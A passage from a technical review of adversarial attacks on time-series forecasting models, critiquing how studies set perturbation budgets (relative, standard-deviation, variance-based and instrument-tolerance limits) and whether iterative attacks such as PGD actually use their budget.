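FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM gave identical results on the Traffic dataset for all four networks, in both white-box and transfer attacks. In the test without temporal consistency, all three raised TimesNet's error by 85.88%.

With α = ε/K, ten steps end exactly where FGSM's single step does if the gradients keep their signs throughout. Momentum then makes no difference because there are no reversals to smooth out. A few sign changes could disappear in the rounding, but many could not. The Traffic dataset covers 862 sensors, so a window of 96 time steps has 82,752 entries, and almost all of their gradients would have had to keep their signs for ten iterations for the results to match.

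That is plausible for a network that behaves almost linearly within the budget, but less plausible for TimesNet. On ETT, iteration increased the damage to TimesNet from 6.2% to 7.0%, so its gradients changed there. It would be odd for them to stay fixed on Traffic while the error nearly doubled.

The tie would also appear if the iterative attacks ran for only one iteration on Traffic, with a step of ε, perhaps to save time on a large dataset. BIM and MI-FGSM would then be identical to FGSM. PGD would still use 75% of its budget on average, because one step of ε from a random start covers the same distance as ten steps of ε/10. The one-step ATSG and the iterative TCA also tie with each other on Traffic, at 103.66% for TimesNet, which fits either explanation. The published results don't show which explanation is correct, so the tie is not good evidence that iteration is useless on traffic data.

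### Larger steps and more iterations

A test on network security data shows the effect of too little total travel. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tried to explain why PGD had been weaker than FGSM in their earlier work. They attacked a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as normal or malicious, using standardised inputs and limits of up to 0.30 standard deviations. They kept the number of steps at ten and varied the step size. They measured robustness as the network's average accuracy over limits from 0 to 0.30, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

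| Attack | Step size | Total travel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | Equal to the limit | Equal to the limit | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD is weaker than FGSM in every row where its total travel (step size times number of steps) is less than the largest limit, and stronger in both rows where it exceeds that limit. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the pattern to clipping at small limits, and treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough to cover a limit of 0.30. Those steps add up to only 0.10, so the default attack could never use more than a third of the largest limit.

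They recommend setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, as Su and colleagues do. This would fix the shortfall for an attack that starts from the clean input and never reverses direction. But in the two strongest attacks in the table, the steps add up to more than ε at every limit, so an entry can reach its limit even after some steps in the wrong direction.

Work on images usually allows much more travel. In one of their best-known tests, Madry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, so each step covers a quarter of the limit and the total travel is five times the limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which examines how PGD attacks develop from step to step, uses the same proportions with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. In that study, the error measure that the attack is meant to raise levelled off before the twentieth step. With these proportions, an entry can move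 from one end of its allowed range to the other in eight steps, which leaves 12 for correcting its direction.

The forecasting study *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* runs PGD for 300 iterations, which takes 30 times as many gradient computations as Su and colleagues' attacks. With a step size α of 0.05, the total travel is 15. How large that is relative to the perturbation limit depends on the units of α, because the limit is ε times the variance of the input, with ε between 0.25 and 1 in the main comparison.

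If α is also scaled by the variance, the attack's steps can add up to between 15 and 60 times its limit. If α is in the units of the series, the result depends on the data. A series with a variance of 100 would have limits of 25 to 100, which the attack could not reach from a clean start. A series with a variance of 0.01 would have limits of at most 0.01, so each step of 0.05 would move an entry from one limit to the other. Stating the step size as a fraction of the limit avoids this ambiguity.

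Large fixed steps can also overshoot the most damaging value for an entry when that value lies inside the budget instead of at its edge, for example when the error peaks at a 6% change and is lower at 10%. The attack then keeps jumping back and forth across the peak and may stop up to a full step away from it. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point found so far. The large early steps let the attack travel far enough, and the smaller later ones let it settle close to a peak.

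### Checking that an attack has used its budget

The simplest check, which needs only the published settings, is to multiply the number of steps by the step size and divide by the limit. A result below 1 means an attack from a clean start can't reach its limit. A result below 2 means an attack from a random start will leave some entries short of the limit. Su and colleagues' settings give exactly 1, which is enough for BIM's clean start but not for PGD's random start.

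Researchers who run the attack can measure the outcome directly and report the average of |u| and the share of entries where |u| equals 1. For FGSM, both values are 1 unless some entries have a gradient of zero. Baronov and colleagues guarantee the same for their trained attack network by applying the sign function to its output during the attack, which sets the size of each change to exactly ε. During training, they instead use a smooth function that keeps each change below ε.

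A low average does not prove that the attack is weak, because the worst perturbation may lie inside the budget. Running the attack for longer is a way to check. In their 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that doubling the number of iterations does not make an attack more successful. The step size must stay fixed in this test. Under the rule α = ε/K, doubling K halves each step, so the total travel doesn't change and PGD would still use 75% of its budget with 1,000 iterations. The error would stay flat as K increased, and a researcher could easily mistake that for convergence. Plotting the error after each step of a single run is more informative, because an error that is still rising at the last step shows that the attack stopped too early.

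Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that iterative attacks outperform single-step ones. BIM's result for iTransformer on Electricity is suspicious because it raised the error by only 5.8%, while FGSM raised it by 8.7%. MI-FGSM also reached 8.7%, which suggests that BIM's steps reversed direction and partly cancelled out, and that momentum reduced this effect. Part of the difference could also come from how Su and colleagues made the standard attacks temporally consistent. They computed a separate perturbation for each window and then picked one at random for each reading, so the final perturbation was a mixture that no single attack had optimised. Researchers should therefore compare iterative and single-step attacks before combining windows.

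In Su and colleagues' test without temporal consistency, two single-step attacks on TimesNet did more damage on Traffic than PGD did under the same 10% limit. PGD raised the squared error by 60%. ATSG, which tries to increase the absolute error instead of the squared error, raised the squared error by 104%. ADJM, which tries to push the forecast up or down, raised it by 105%. The worst perturbation within the budget must be at least as damaging as ADJM's, so the PGD result underestimates the damage that a 10% budget allows by more than 40%.

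## The case for limits proportional to normal variation

Relative and spread-scaled budgets are both independent of units, but a relative budget defines a small change as a fraction of the variable's current value, while a spread-scaled budget defines it as a fraction of the variable's usual variation.

These standards can give very different limits. In the three-variable example, the 10% relative limit on load is 92 MW, or 77% of the load's standard deviation of 120 MW. The limit on temperature is 0.2 °C, or 2.5% of its standard deviation of 8 °C. Measured against normal variation, the attacker has about 31 times as much freedom with the load as with the temperature, although both limits are 10%.

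### Many scales have an arbitrary zero

A percentage of a temperature depends on where the scale puts zero. A reading of 2 °C is also 35.6 °F or 275.15 K. Ten per cent of it is 0.2 °C on the Celsius scale, 3.56 °F on the Fahrenheit scale (a change of about 2 °C) and 27.5 K on the Kelvin scale. The choice of scale alone therefore changes how far the attacker can move the reading by a factor of more than 100.

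The limit also varies oddly within one scale. In Celsius, an attacker could alter a reading of 30 °C by 3 degrees but could not alter a reading of 0 °C at all, although a thermometer is no harder to tamper with in freezing weather. The power exchange has a similar problem despite having a real zero, meaning no power is flowing. The flow often changes direction, so many readings are close to zero and have tiny limits, even though the flow routinely swings by 60 MW either way.

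The standard deviation avoids both problems because it measures distances from the mean. Adding a constant to every reading moves the mean by the same amount, so those distances don't change. The example's standard deviation of 8 °C is also 8 K, or 14.4 °F, so 10% of it is the same physical change on every scale.

| Budget | Limit | If every value is 1,000 times larger because the unit changes | If every value rises by a constant | If a value is zero |
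|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | ε | Physical limit is 1,000 times smaller | No effect | Limit is ε |
| Relative | ε·\|v\| | No effect | Limit changes | No change allowed |
| Standard deviation | ε·σ | No effect | No effect | Limit is ε·σ |
| Variance | ε·σ² | Physical limit is 1,000 times larger | No effect | Limit is ε·σ² |

Only the standard-deviation budget is unaffected by both kinds of rescaling and still lets the attacker change a value of zero. But it allows no change to a variable that never varies, such as the output of a stuck sensor, because its standard deviation is zero.

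A fixed limit on standardised data is proportional to each variable's normal variation only if researchers standardise each variable separately. Alemany and Pissinou applied the same limit, of up to 1, to 22 body-motion and vital-sign variables. They mention normalising the data but don't specify the method, so a reader can't convert their limit into standard deviations.

### Three meanings of "10%"

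Applying a relative budget to standardised data does not produce a standard-deviation budget. Standardising moves zero to the variable's mean, so the limit becomes 10% of the distance from the mean, or ε·|v − mean| in the original units. The example shows how much the three versions differ:

| Variable | 10% of the raw value | 10% of the standardised value | 10% of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
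| Load, 920 MW | 92 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| Temperature, 2 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Power exchange, −30 MW | 3 MW | 3 MW | 6 MW |

The last two columns agree for load and temperature only because both readings are exactly one standard deviation from their means. The exchange is half a standard deviation from its mean, so its limit in the middle column is half its limit in the last column. For a load of exactly 800 MW, the mean, the limit in the middle column would be zero.

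If a variable follows a normal distribution, a limit of 10% of the standardised value averages about 0.08 standard deviations. About 8% of readings lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean, and for those the limit is below 0.01 standard deviations, or 1.2 MW of load. The attacker can therefore alter unusual readings the most and typical ones hardly at all. Neither argument for percentages supports this pattern, because the limit is a share of neither the physical quantity nor the variable's normal variation.

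Su and colleagues do not state whether their 10% applies to raw or standardised values. They define v as an observation in a "raw time series" and describe the limit as 10% of the "original magnitude", which suggests raw values. However, their reported errors look like errors on standardised data, and the simplest attack to program would alter the standardised values the model receives. The choice matters because switching from raw to standardised values would make the load limit almost eight times smaller but the temperature limit four times larger.

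The choice of budget also changes which sensor looks most dangerous. Under a standard-deviation budget, the largest increase in error is, to first order, ε times the sum of σ(d) × |g(t,d)| over all entries. With the gradients assumed earlier, a 10% budget adds 0.12 to the error through the load, 0.40 through the temperature and 0.12 through the exchange, for a total of 0.64. Temperature accounts for 63% of this increase, whereas load accounted for 85% under the relative budget. If the load varies by 120 MW and the temperature by 8 °C, the operator has good reason to worry about the weather feed, which would be easy to miss under a relative budget.

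### A limit based on the variance

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* is the largest of the forecasting studies that scale the budget by the spread of the data. It tests six foundation models, which developers pretrain on many datasets so that users can apply them to new series without further training. Each change is limited to ε times the variance of the input window. The attack may alter at most a share r of the window's 128 steps, so r = 0.25 allows changes to 32 of them.

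By default, the attack changes the most recent steps, because the gradients were usually largest near the start of the forecast. The researchers averaged the results of the main comparison over 16 budgets, with ε and r each set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Scaling by the variance was meant to make the limit consistent across series of different sizes, but the variance has squared units. The load's standard deviation of 120 MW gives a variance of 14,400, so with ε = 0.25 the limit is 3,600 MW, almost four times the load. In gigawatts, the standard deviation is 0.12 and the variance is 0.0144, so the same ε gives a limit of 0.0036 GW, or 3.6 MW, which is a thousand times smaller.

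The problem disappears if researchers first standardise each window, because its variance and standard deviation are then both 1. If they standardise with the training data's statistics instead, windows that vary little still get disproportionately small limits, because a window with half the usual standard deviation has a quarter of the usual variance.

The paper describes the perturbations as changes to "raw inputs", but the results on US births are hard to reconcile with limits based on the variance in raw units. About 10,000 babies are born in the United States each day. If the daily count had a standard deviation of 1,000, its variance would be 1,000,000, and even the smallest limit would be 250,000 births. Changes of that size should ruin any forecast, yet the error of one model, UniTS, rose by only 6%.

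A small step size could explain the UniTS result but not the others. If the attack's 300 steps of 0.05 were measured in births, they would add up to at most 15 births, far too few to explain why the error of another model, TimesFM, rose thirtyfold on the same data. Both results would fit better if the inputs were standardised, in which case the limits were probably around 0.25 to 1 standard deviation.

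The eight datasets cover solar power, electricity consumption, electricity transformers, road traffic, cloud computing, weather, sales and births. Error is the sum of the absolute forecast errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The table gives the rise in this error relative to clean data, averaged over the eight datasets. The gradient attack is PGD. The query attack, SimBA, needs only the model's forecasts. It tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that help.

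| Model | Rise in error, gradient attack | Rise in error, query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| Chronos | Not tested | 43% |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 135% |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into discrete categories, so the attacker has no usable gradients. TimesFM was the most vulnerable by far. On solar power, its error rose from 0.36 to roughly 18, meaning the average forecast error was about 18 times the average true value. TimesFM was also among the most accurate models on clean data, so high accuracy did not imply robustness.

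TimeMoE is probably less safe than its result under the gradient attack suggests. The query attack did more than twice as much damage with less information, so the gradient attack evidently missed much worse perturbations within the same budget. The researchers suspect that TimeMoE's design, which routes inputs to different specialist subnetworks, disrupts the gradients.

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* describes its perturbations as "minimal", but this is doubtful by the standard of normal variation. The average ε in the table is 0.625, which would allow load changes of 75 MW at every altered step even if the inputs were standardised. The averages also combine mild and severe budgets, so they don't show how much damage a limit of 0.25 does by itself. The variance rule and these results come from the paper's first version, from May 2025, and a revised version followed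 in December 2025.

### A limit in standard deviations

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu et al., 2024) sets its limits in standard deviations. It studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters the training data so that the model forecasts a chosen target pattern whenever a short "trigger" pattern appears in the input. The trigger lasts four time steps and may deviate by up to 0.2 standard deviations. The target pattern, which the attacker must also insert into the training data, lasts seven steps and may deviate by up to 0.4 standard deviations. In the three-variable example, the trigger limits would be 24 MW, 1.6 °C and 12 MW.

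Using the standard deviation has a practical advantage in this kind of attack. An attacker who falsifies live data has to prepare the trigger before the true readings arrive, so they can't calculate 10% of those readings, but the standard deviation of the training data is available in advance.

For the same reason, Lin and colleagues measure the deviation from the last clean reading instead of from the true values that the trigger replaces. The false reading can therefore differ from the true value by more than the limit. With a limit of 1.6 °C and a last clean reading of 2 °C, the false reading must lie between 0.4 and 3.6 °C. If the true temperature rises to 6 °C while the trigger is active, the false reading is wrong by 2.4 to 5.6 °C.

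Lin and colleagues' attack worked on all five of their datasets. On one set of Californian traffic data, it cut the average distance between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 35.6 to 17.5. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the altered stretches. Lin and colleagues did not compare their budget with other kinds, so the result doesn't show that scaling by the standard deviation hid the attack.

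They also define the unit only as "the standard deviation of the training set", without saying whether each variable has its own. This makes little difference for traffic sensors that all measure the same thing. But their weather data have 21 variables, and a single standard deviation would give all of them the same absolute budget despite their different units.

### Taking correlations into account

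Separate limits for each variable ignore the fact that variables move together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, propose a more general budget:

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε.

Here Ω is a matrix that rescales the perturbation before the norm measures its size. Under the L-infinity norm, a diagonal Ω with entries 1/σ(d) gives the standard-deviation budget, and one with entries 1/|v(t,d)| gives the relative budget. A full matrix can also give some combinations of changes a larger measured size than others.

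Their main version uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the perturbation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For uncorrelated variables, this divides each variable's change by that variable's standard deviation and takes the Euclidean norm. For correlated variables, a change that follows their usual relationship counts as smaller than a change of the same size that breaks it.

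Suppose that load and temperature have a correlation of −0.6, because people use more heating in cold weather. Raising the load by 12 MW and lowering the temperature by 0.8 °C moves each variable by 0.1 standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis distance of the combined change is 0.11. If the attacker instead raises both variables by the same amounts, the distance is 0.22. It is twice as large because load and temperature rarely rise together.

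Erdemir and colleagues tested whether training with such budgets makes models more robust. They trained small neural networks on attacked examples, using either equal limits for all features or limits based on the Mahalanobis distance, and kept the average size of the changes about the same. They then tested a PDF malware detector on malicious files that an independent attack had modified to evade detection. The detector caught 11.1% of these files after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with equal limits and 92.9% after training with Mahalanobis limits.

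In one test on spam accounts, the Mahalanobis-trained network withstood 81% of one-step attacks, compared with 40% for the other network. These attacks used equal limits for all features, so Mahalanobis training also helped against attacks that were not shaped by the covariance.

The evidence that these perturbations are more realistic is weaker. Across 1,660 altered spam accounts, Erdemir and colleagues found an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.28 for their method and 2.1 for equal limits. But their method restricts this distance, so a lower figure is unsurprising. Erdemir and colleagues also assume that the data follow a normal distribution, and without that assumption a small distance does not make a perturbation statistically typical.

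None of their data are time series, and the method would be harder to apply to forecasting. A window of 96 steps and three variables has 288 entries, so its covariance matrix has 41,616 distinct values to estimate. A window of the same length over the 862 sensors of the Traffic dataset would require about 3.4 billion. A forecasting version would need a simpler covariance matrix, such as one that covers the variables but not the time steps.

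### When a share of the value makes more sense

The objection about arbitrary zeros does not apply to prices, loads or solar output. A solar farm produces nothing at midnight, and a relative budget keeps that reading at zero, while a standard-deviation budget lets the attacker make it positive or even negative. A relative budget below 100% also cannot turn a positive price or load negative.

A relative budget also suits series that grow. Suppose a share price rises steadily from $10 to $200 over 20 years. Its standard deviation over the whole period is about $55, so a limit of 10% of that is $5.50, which is more than half the price at the start but less than 3% of it at the end. Price movements tend to grow with the price, so a single dollar limit is too loose in the early years and may be too tight in the later ones.

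A limit can combine the two approaches if it is based on the spread of percentage changes. If a share's daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a limit of a tenth of that is 0.15% of the current price. The limit then follows the price, and the share's normal volatility determines the percentage. By this measure, a 10% relative budget is very large, at more than six times the standard deviation.

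Any measure of spread also depends on the period it covers. The temperature might have a standard deviation of 8 °C over a year but 3 °C within January, so a 10% limit would be either 0.8 °C or 0.3 °C. Lin and colleagues measure spread over the whole training set, while *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* uses the input window. Its 128 steps cover less than 11 hours of five-minute traffic data but about four months of daily births. The traffic window may miss much of the daily cycle, while the births window includes 18 weekends. The same ε therefore sets a limit relative to different kinds of variation in each dataset.

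Like Euclidean limits, window-based limits are awkward for temporally consistent attacks. The spread changes as the window slides forward, so the perturbation to each value must satisfy the smallest of up to 96 limits, one for each window that contains the value. Measuring the spread over the whole training set avoids this problem.

Even with a fixed period, the standard deviation is only a rough measure of "usual movement" because it ignores the order of the readings. Shuffling a year of hourly temperatures would leave the standard deviation at 8 °C, but the temperature would change far more from hour to hour. If the real temperature normally changes by about half a degree per hour, an attack that alternately adds and subtracts 0.8 °C introduces hourly swings of 1.6 °C while staying within a tenth of a standard deviation.

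Finally, a few bad readings can inflate the limit for all the others. Suppose 1,000 load readings have a mean of 800 MW and a standard deviation of 120 MW, and a typing error changes one of them to 9,200 MW. The standard deviation rises to about 291 MW, so a limit of 10% of the standard deviation rises from 12 MW to 29 MW for every reading. A variance-based limit would become almost six times larger. Under a relative budget, only the limit for the faulty reading changes.

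Scaling by the full range is even more vulnerable, because a single extreme value can set the range. Erdemir and colleagues chose standardisation over scaling by the minimum and maximum partly for this reason. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the readings, would hardly change in the load example. A limit based on it would adjust to the units and ignore any constant offset, as one based on the standard deviation does, but one typing error would give the attacker hardly any more room.

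## The case for limits in physical units

A variable's standard deviation measures how much the quantity varies, not how accurately instruments measure it. Outdoor temperature might have a standard deviation of 8 °C, while the thermometer that records it is rarely wrong by more than 0.5 °C. Supporters of physical limits consider a change plausible if an instrument in normal working order could have reported the altered value, so they set each limit to the instrument's usual error.

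A limit in physical units does not depend on the scale's zero point or the period the data cover, and a typing error in the record does not widen it. For standardised inputs, the limit is divided by the standard deviation, so the thermometer's 0.5 °C becomes 0.0625 when the standard deviation is 8 °C.

### How manufacturers state accuracy

Instruments make two main kinds of error. An offset error is the same at every reading, as when a kitchen scale always shows 2 grams too much. A gain error grows with the reading, as when a scale always shows 1% too much. According to a technical note on the electronics site xDevs, offset error dominates low in an instrument's range, and gain error becomes significant near the top. An absolute budget corresponds to pure offset error and a relative budget to pure gain error, but most instruments have both.

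Manufacturers therefore state accuracy as a percentage of the reading, as a percentage of full scale (the highest value the instrument can measure), or as a mixture. Additel's *Understanding Accuracy Specifications for Digital Pressure Sensors* gives the example of a sensor accurate to 0.1% of the reading over most of its range, and to 0.02% of full scale in the bottom fifth. If full scale is 100 bar, the tolerance is 0.1 bar at the top, 0.05 bar at 50 bar, and 0.02 bar everywhere below 20 bar. The corresponding budget is

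b = max(a, ε|v|), with a = 0.02 bar and ε = 0.001.

Other manufacturers add the two terms. Weschler's *Meter Accuracy Explained* describes a digital voltmeter that is accurate to 0.1% of the reading plus two units of the last digit, which together make 3 millivolts at a reading of 1 volt. This gives the budget

b = a + ε|v|, with a = 0.002 V and ε = 0.001.

The tolerance is 0.3% of the reading at 1 volt but only 0.12% at 10 volts. Weschler's other example is an analogue meter accurate to 1% of its range, which can be wrong by 10% of the reading at a tenth of full scale. A 10% relative budget would match that meter's accuracy only at that point.

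For the same a and ε, the sum is between one and two times the maximum. Both versions let a reading near zero change by at least a. Manufacturers often give only a fixed amount for thermometers, in which case ε is zero.

In the three-variable example, suppose the load meter is accurate to 2% of the reading, the thermometer to 0.5 °C, and the exchange meter to 0.5% of a full scale of 400 MW. The gradients are those assumed earlier.

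| Variable | 10% relative limit | Physical limit | Added error under the physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, 920 MW | 92 MW | 18.4 MW | 0.18 |
| Temperature, 2 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.25 |
| Power exchange, −30 MW | 3 MW | 2 MW | 0.04 |
| **Total** | | | **0.47** |

By these tolerances, the relative budget is five times too large for the load and less than half as large as it should be for the temperature. With the tolerances as limits, the total damage is less than half of the 1.08 under the relative budget.

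### Glucose meters and electricity meters

ISO 15197:2013, the accuracy standard for home blood-glucose meters, has the form of a mixed budget. According to *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems*, it requires at least 95% of a meter's results to be within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. The two limits are equal at 100 mg/dL, so the tolerance for a laboratory value v is max(15, 0.15|v|) mg/dL. The 2003 edition was looser and allowed 20% from 75 mg/dL upwards.

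| True glucose | 10% relative limit | 2013 tolerance | 2003 tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg/dL | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 mg/dL | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 300 mg/dL | 30 | 45 | 60 |

A 10% budget stays inside the 2013 tolerance at every level, but it is much tighter at the low end, where a wrong reading can be most dangerous. Doctors usually treat a value below 70 mg/dL as low. If the true value is 60, an attacker with a 10% budget can report at most 66, which is still low. A meter that meets the standard could read 75, above the cutoff. A robustness test with the 10% rule would exclude an error that the meter could make without an attacker.

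The standard is only a rough guide to real errors. Up to 5% of a meter's results may fall outside these tolerances, and *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* reports that an "alarming number" of meters on sale do not meet the standard. It also covers finger-prick meters, whereas glucose forecasting models usually use data from continuous monitors worn on the body. *Denoising Data with Measurement Error Using a Reproducing Kernel-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) puts the average error of continuous monitors at about 10% of the true value, down from about 20% in earlier devices. If those errors are normally distributed around zero, roughly 42% of readings are off by more than 10%, so a 10% change to a single reading is unremarkable.

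It would be remarkable in an electricity meter. European rules divide meters into three accuracy classes. Between 5 and 30 °C, a single-phase meter may be wrong by 3.5% in class A, 2% in class B, and 1% or 0.7% in class C, depending on the current. In extreme heat or cold, the class A limit rises to 9%. These limits predate a 2026 directive that amended the rules for smart and direct-current meters.

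When a household draws 2 kW, a class B meter may be off by 40 watts, while a 10% budget lets an attacker change the reading by up to 200 watts. The gap is wider for a regional load, which sums many meters. If 10,000 equal households have independent meter errors of typically 2%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by only 0.02%. A 10% change is well within tolerance for a glucose meter, five times the tolerance of a class B household meter, and perhaps hundreds of times the typical error of a regional total.

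### Attacks with physical limits

Chen and colleagues set their limits in degrees Fahrenheit when they attacked forecasts of Switzerland's electricity load, which normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Changing the temperature inputs by at most 1 °F, or about half a degree Celsius, moved some hourly load forecasts by more than 500 MW. With a limit of 5 °F, some errors exceeded 1,200 MW.

They also simulated a grid operator who used the falsified load forecasts to decide a day ahead which of seven generators to run. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down with temperature changes of up to 4 °F, too few generators were ready, and supply fell short of demand on 27% to 31% of the days tested.

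Chen and colleagues chose these limits to avoid detection rather than to match the usual error of a weather forecast. A day-ahead temperature forecast can easily be wrong by 1 °F, so their smallest limit passes the honest-instrument test, at least for a single hour. But the clean temperature inputs were also day-ahead forecasts, and the load forecasts based on them were wrong by less than 2% on average. The ordinary errors in those inputs evidently did far less harm than the attack, so the size of the temperature changes probably doesn't fully explain the damage.

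*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) separates size from arrangement more directly, using a simulated wind farm of two turbines, one downwind of the other. A central controller can turn the upwind turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the downwind one. The controller reads the current and ten previous values of each turbine's wind speed, wind direction, orientation and power.

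A second neural network, the adversary, falsifies these readings to reduce the power output. Quick and colleagues limited its errors to 4 m/s in wind speed, 10° in wind direction, 20° in orientation and 0.5 MW in power. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds. For comparison, they trained one controller on random errors, each a constant bias within the same limits, with some independent noise added for wind speed and direction.

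Against an adversary, the controller trained on random errors produced 39% less power in the worst case than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained against successive adversaries still produced 7.9% more than that baseline in its own worst case. Quick and colleagues warn that other training runs would almost certainly give different numbers, and the simulation had no turbulence. Still, the 39% loss shows that a controller can cope with random errors of a given size and fail badly when an adversary chooses errors of the same size.

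The experiment is weaker evidence about realistic sensor errors. The simulated wind blew at 6 to 7 m/s, so an error of 4 m/s is about 60% of the true value. It is also eight times the standard deviation of the random noise that Quick and colleagues gave the same sensor. A limit in metres per second is easy to compare with an anemometer's data sheet, but it may still be far larger than the error listed there.

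Fink and colleagues base their limits on noise measured in ordinary recordings. They treat the electronic noise in each beam-loss monitor at CERN as normally distributed and set the limit at a multiple of that noise's standard deviation, with a larger allowance for beam fluctuations that both monitors share. The limits are 0.02 of each signal's standard deviation within the window for the electronic part and 0.10 for the shared part. The budget therefore scales with each signal's spread, although the fractions come from the instrument's recordings.

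Under this budget, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 79.4%. It fell to 87.2% with half the budget and to 39.2% with twice the budget. The result depends heavily on the noise estimate, and an engineer who overestimated the noise by a factor of two would conclude that the classifier is wrong most of the time.

Weather forecasting offers another way to derive a limit from observation error. Forecasters combine measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations into a single estimate of the atmosphere on a global grid. The difference between this estimate and a short-range forecast made just before it is called the background error. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) uses the background error to estimate how much noise an attacker could add by controlling one satellite.

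About 100 weather satellites supply data to Europe's main forecasting centre, so an average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. To be cautious, Imgrund and colleagues let the attack increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The changes to each variable also had to average to zero over the globe, because one satellite could not shift the whole planet's temperature.

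An attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model, targeted 100 randomly chosen cities by altering the grid two days before the target time. At the full limit, it raised the forecast by an average of 30.7 m/s for wind speed, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for rain over 12 hours. The increase in wind speed is comparable to the winds of a Category 1 hurricane. A third of the limit was enough, on average, to make GenCast forecast extreme wind or heat where there was none.

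This is the best-grounded of these limits, but unlike an L-infinity budget, it caps the standard deviation of the changes rather than the size of each one. An attacker who changed only one of the 65,160 grid points could change its value by about 255 times the permitted standard deviation. The attack also alters the finished grid, whereas someone who controlled a satellite could alter only the measurements that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their cautious limit makes up for this difference.

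### A tolerance used in full at every step

A series of errors can be implausible even when each one is within the instrument's tolerance. Suppose a sensor's errors are normally distributed and 95% of them fall within its tolerance. An attack that uses the full tolerance on 96 readings shifts each one by 1.96 standard deviations in the direction that harms the forecast. The sensor's own error is at least that large in that direction only 2.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening 96 times in a row is 0.025⁹⁶, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴.

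That number somewhat overstates how unrealistic the attack is, because any precise sequence of 96 errors is extremely unlikely. A better test is how often ordinary measurement errors would do as much damage. If every reading matters equally, the damage depends on the sum of the errors, each counted as positive when it is harmful. Let σ be the standard deviation of one error. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √96 × σ, or 9.8σ. The attack's sum is 96 × 1.96σ, or 188σ, which is 19 times that standard deviation.

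An attack that used only a tenth of the tolerance would be much easier to mistake for random error. Its sum would be 1.9 standard deviations, and random errors do at least that much damage about 3% of the time. The ratio of the attack's sum to the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of readings, so the same tolerance becomes less realistic as the window gets longer or the attacker alters more variables.

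In another respect, the tolerance is too strict. An attack under this budget must keep all 96 readings within tolerance. A sensor that keeps 95% of its readings within tolerance will usually stray outside it a few times in 96 readings, and will keep all 96 inside less than 1% of the time.

These figures assume independent errors, but a badly calibrated thermometer may read high all day. Quick and colleagues point out that engineers rarely know how sensor errors are correlated over time, and the correlation greatly affects the calculation. The table assumes that every pair of errors has the same correlation and that raising any reading harms the forecast.

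| Correlation between errors | Size of the attack, in standard deviations of the honest sum | Chance that honest errors do as much damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | Less than 1 in 10⁸⁰ |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | About 1 in 650 million |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | About 1 in 340 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 in 40 |

The full-tolerance attack is quite believable for the sensor in the bottom row, which has a constant bias. But a constant bias shifts every reading in the same direction. If the forecast gets worse when some readings rise and others fall, the bias's effects on the forecast partly cancel, and the attack's pattern is again very unlikely.

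Weather models show the same contrast between random and directed errors. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) recall that random, independent noise in the starting conditions barely changes the average forecast of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. They then computed changes to the starting conditions that pulled its 24-hour temperature forecast towards the conditions of four days later. This first attack had no size limit, so the size of the changes may explain part of the difference from random noise.

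The European rules for electricity meters set percentage limits on error, and they also forbid a meter to "exploit" its permitted errors or to favour one party systematically. A meter that overcharged every customer by 1.9% would be within the class B percentage limit but would still break the rules.

### Attackers who control the data

Instrument tolerances describe accidental errors in sensor readings, but an attacker who can write to the data feed can replace a reading with any number the receiving software accepts, however accurate the sensor is.

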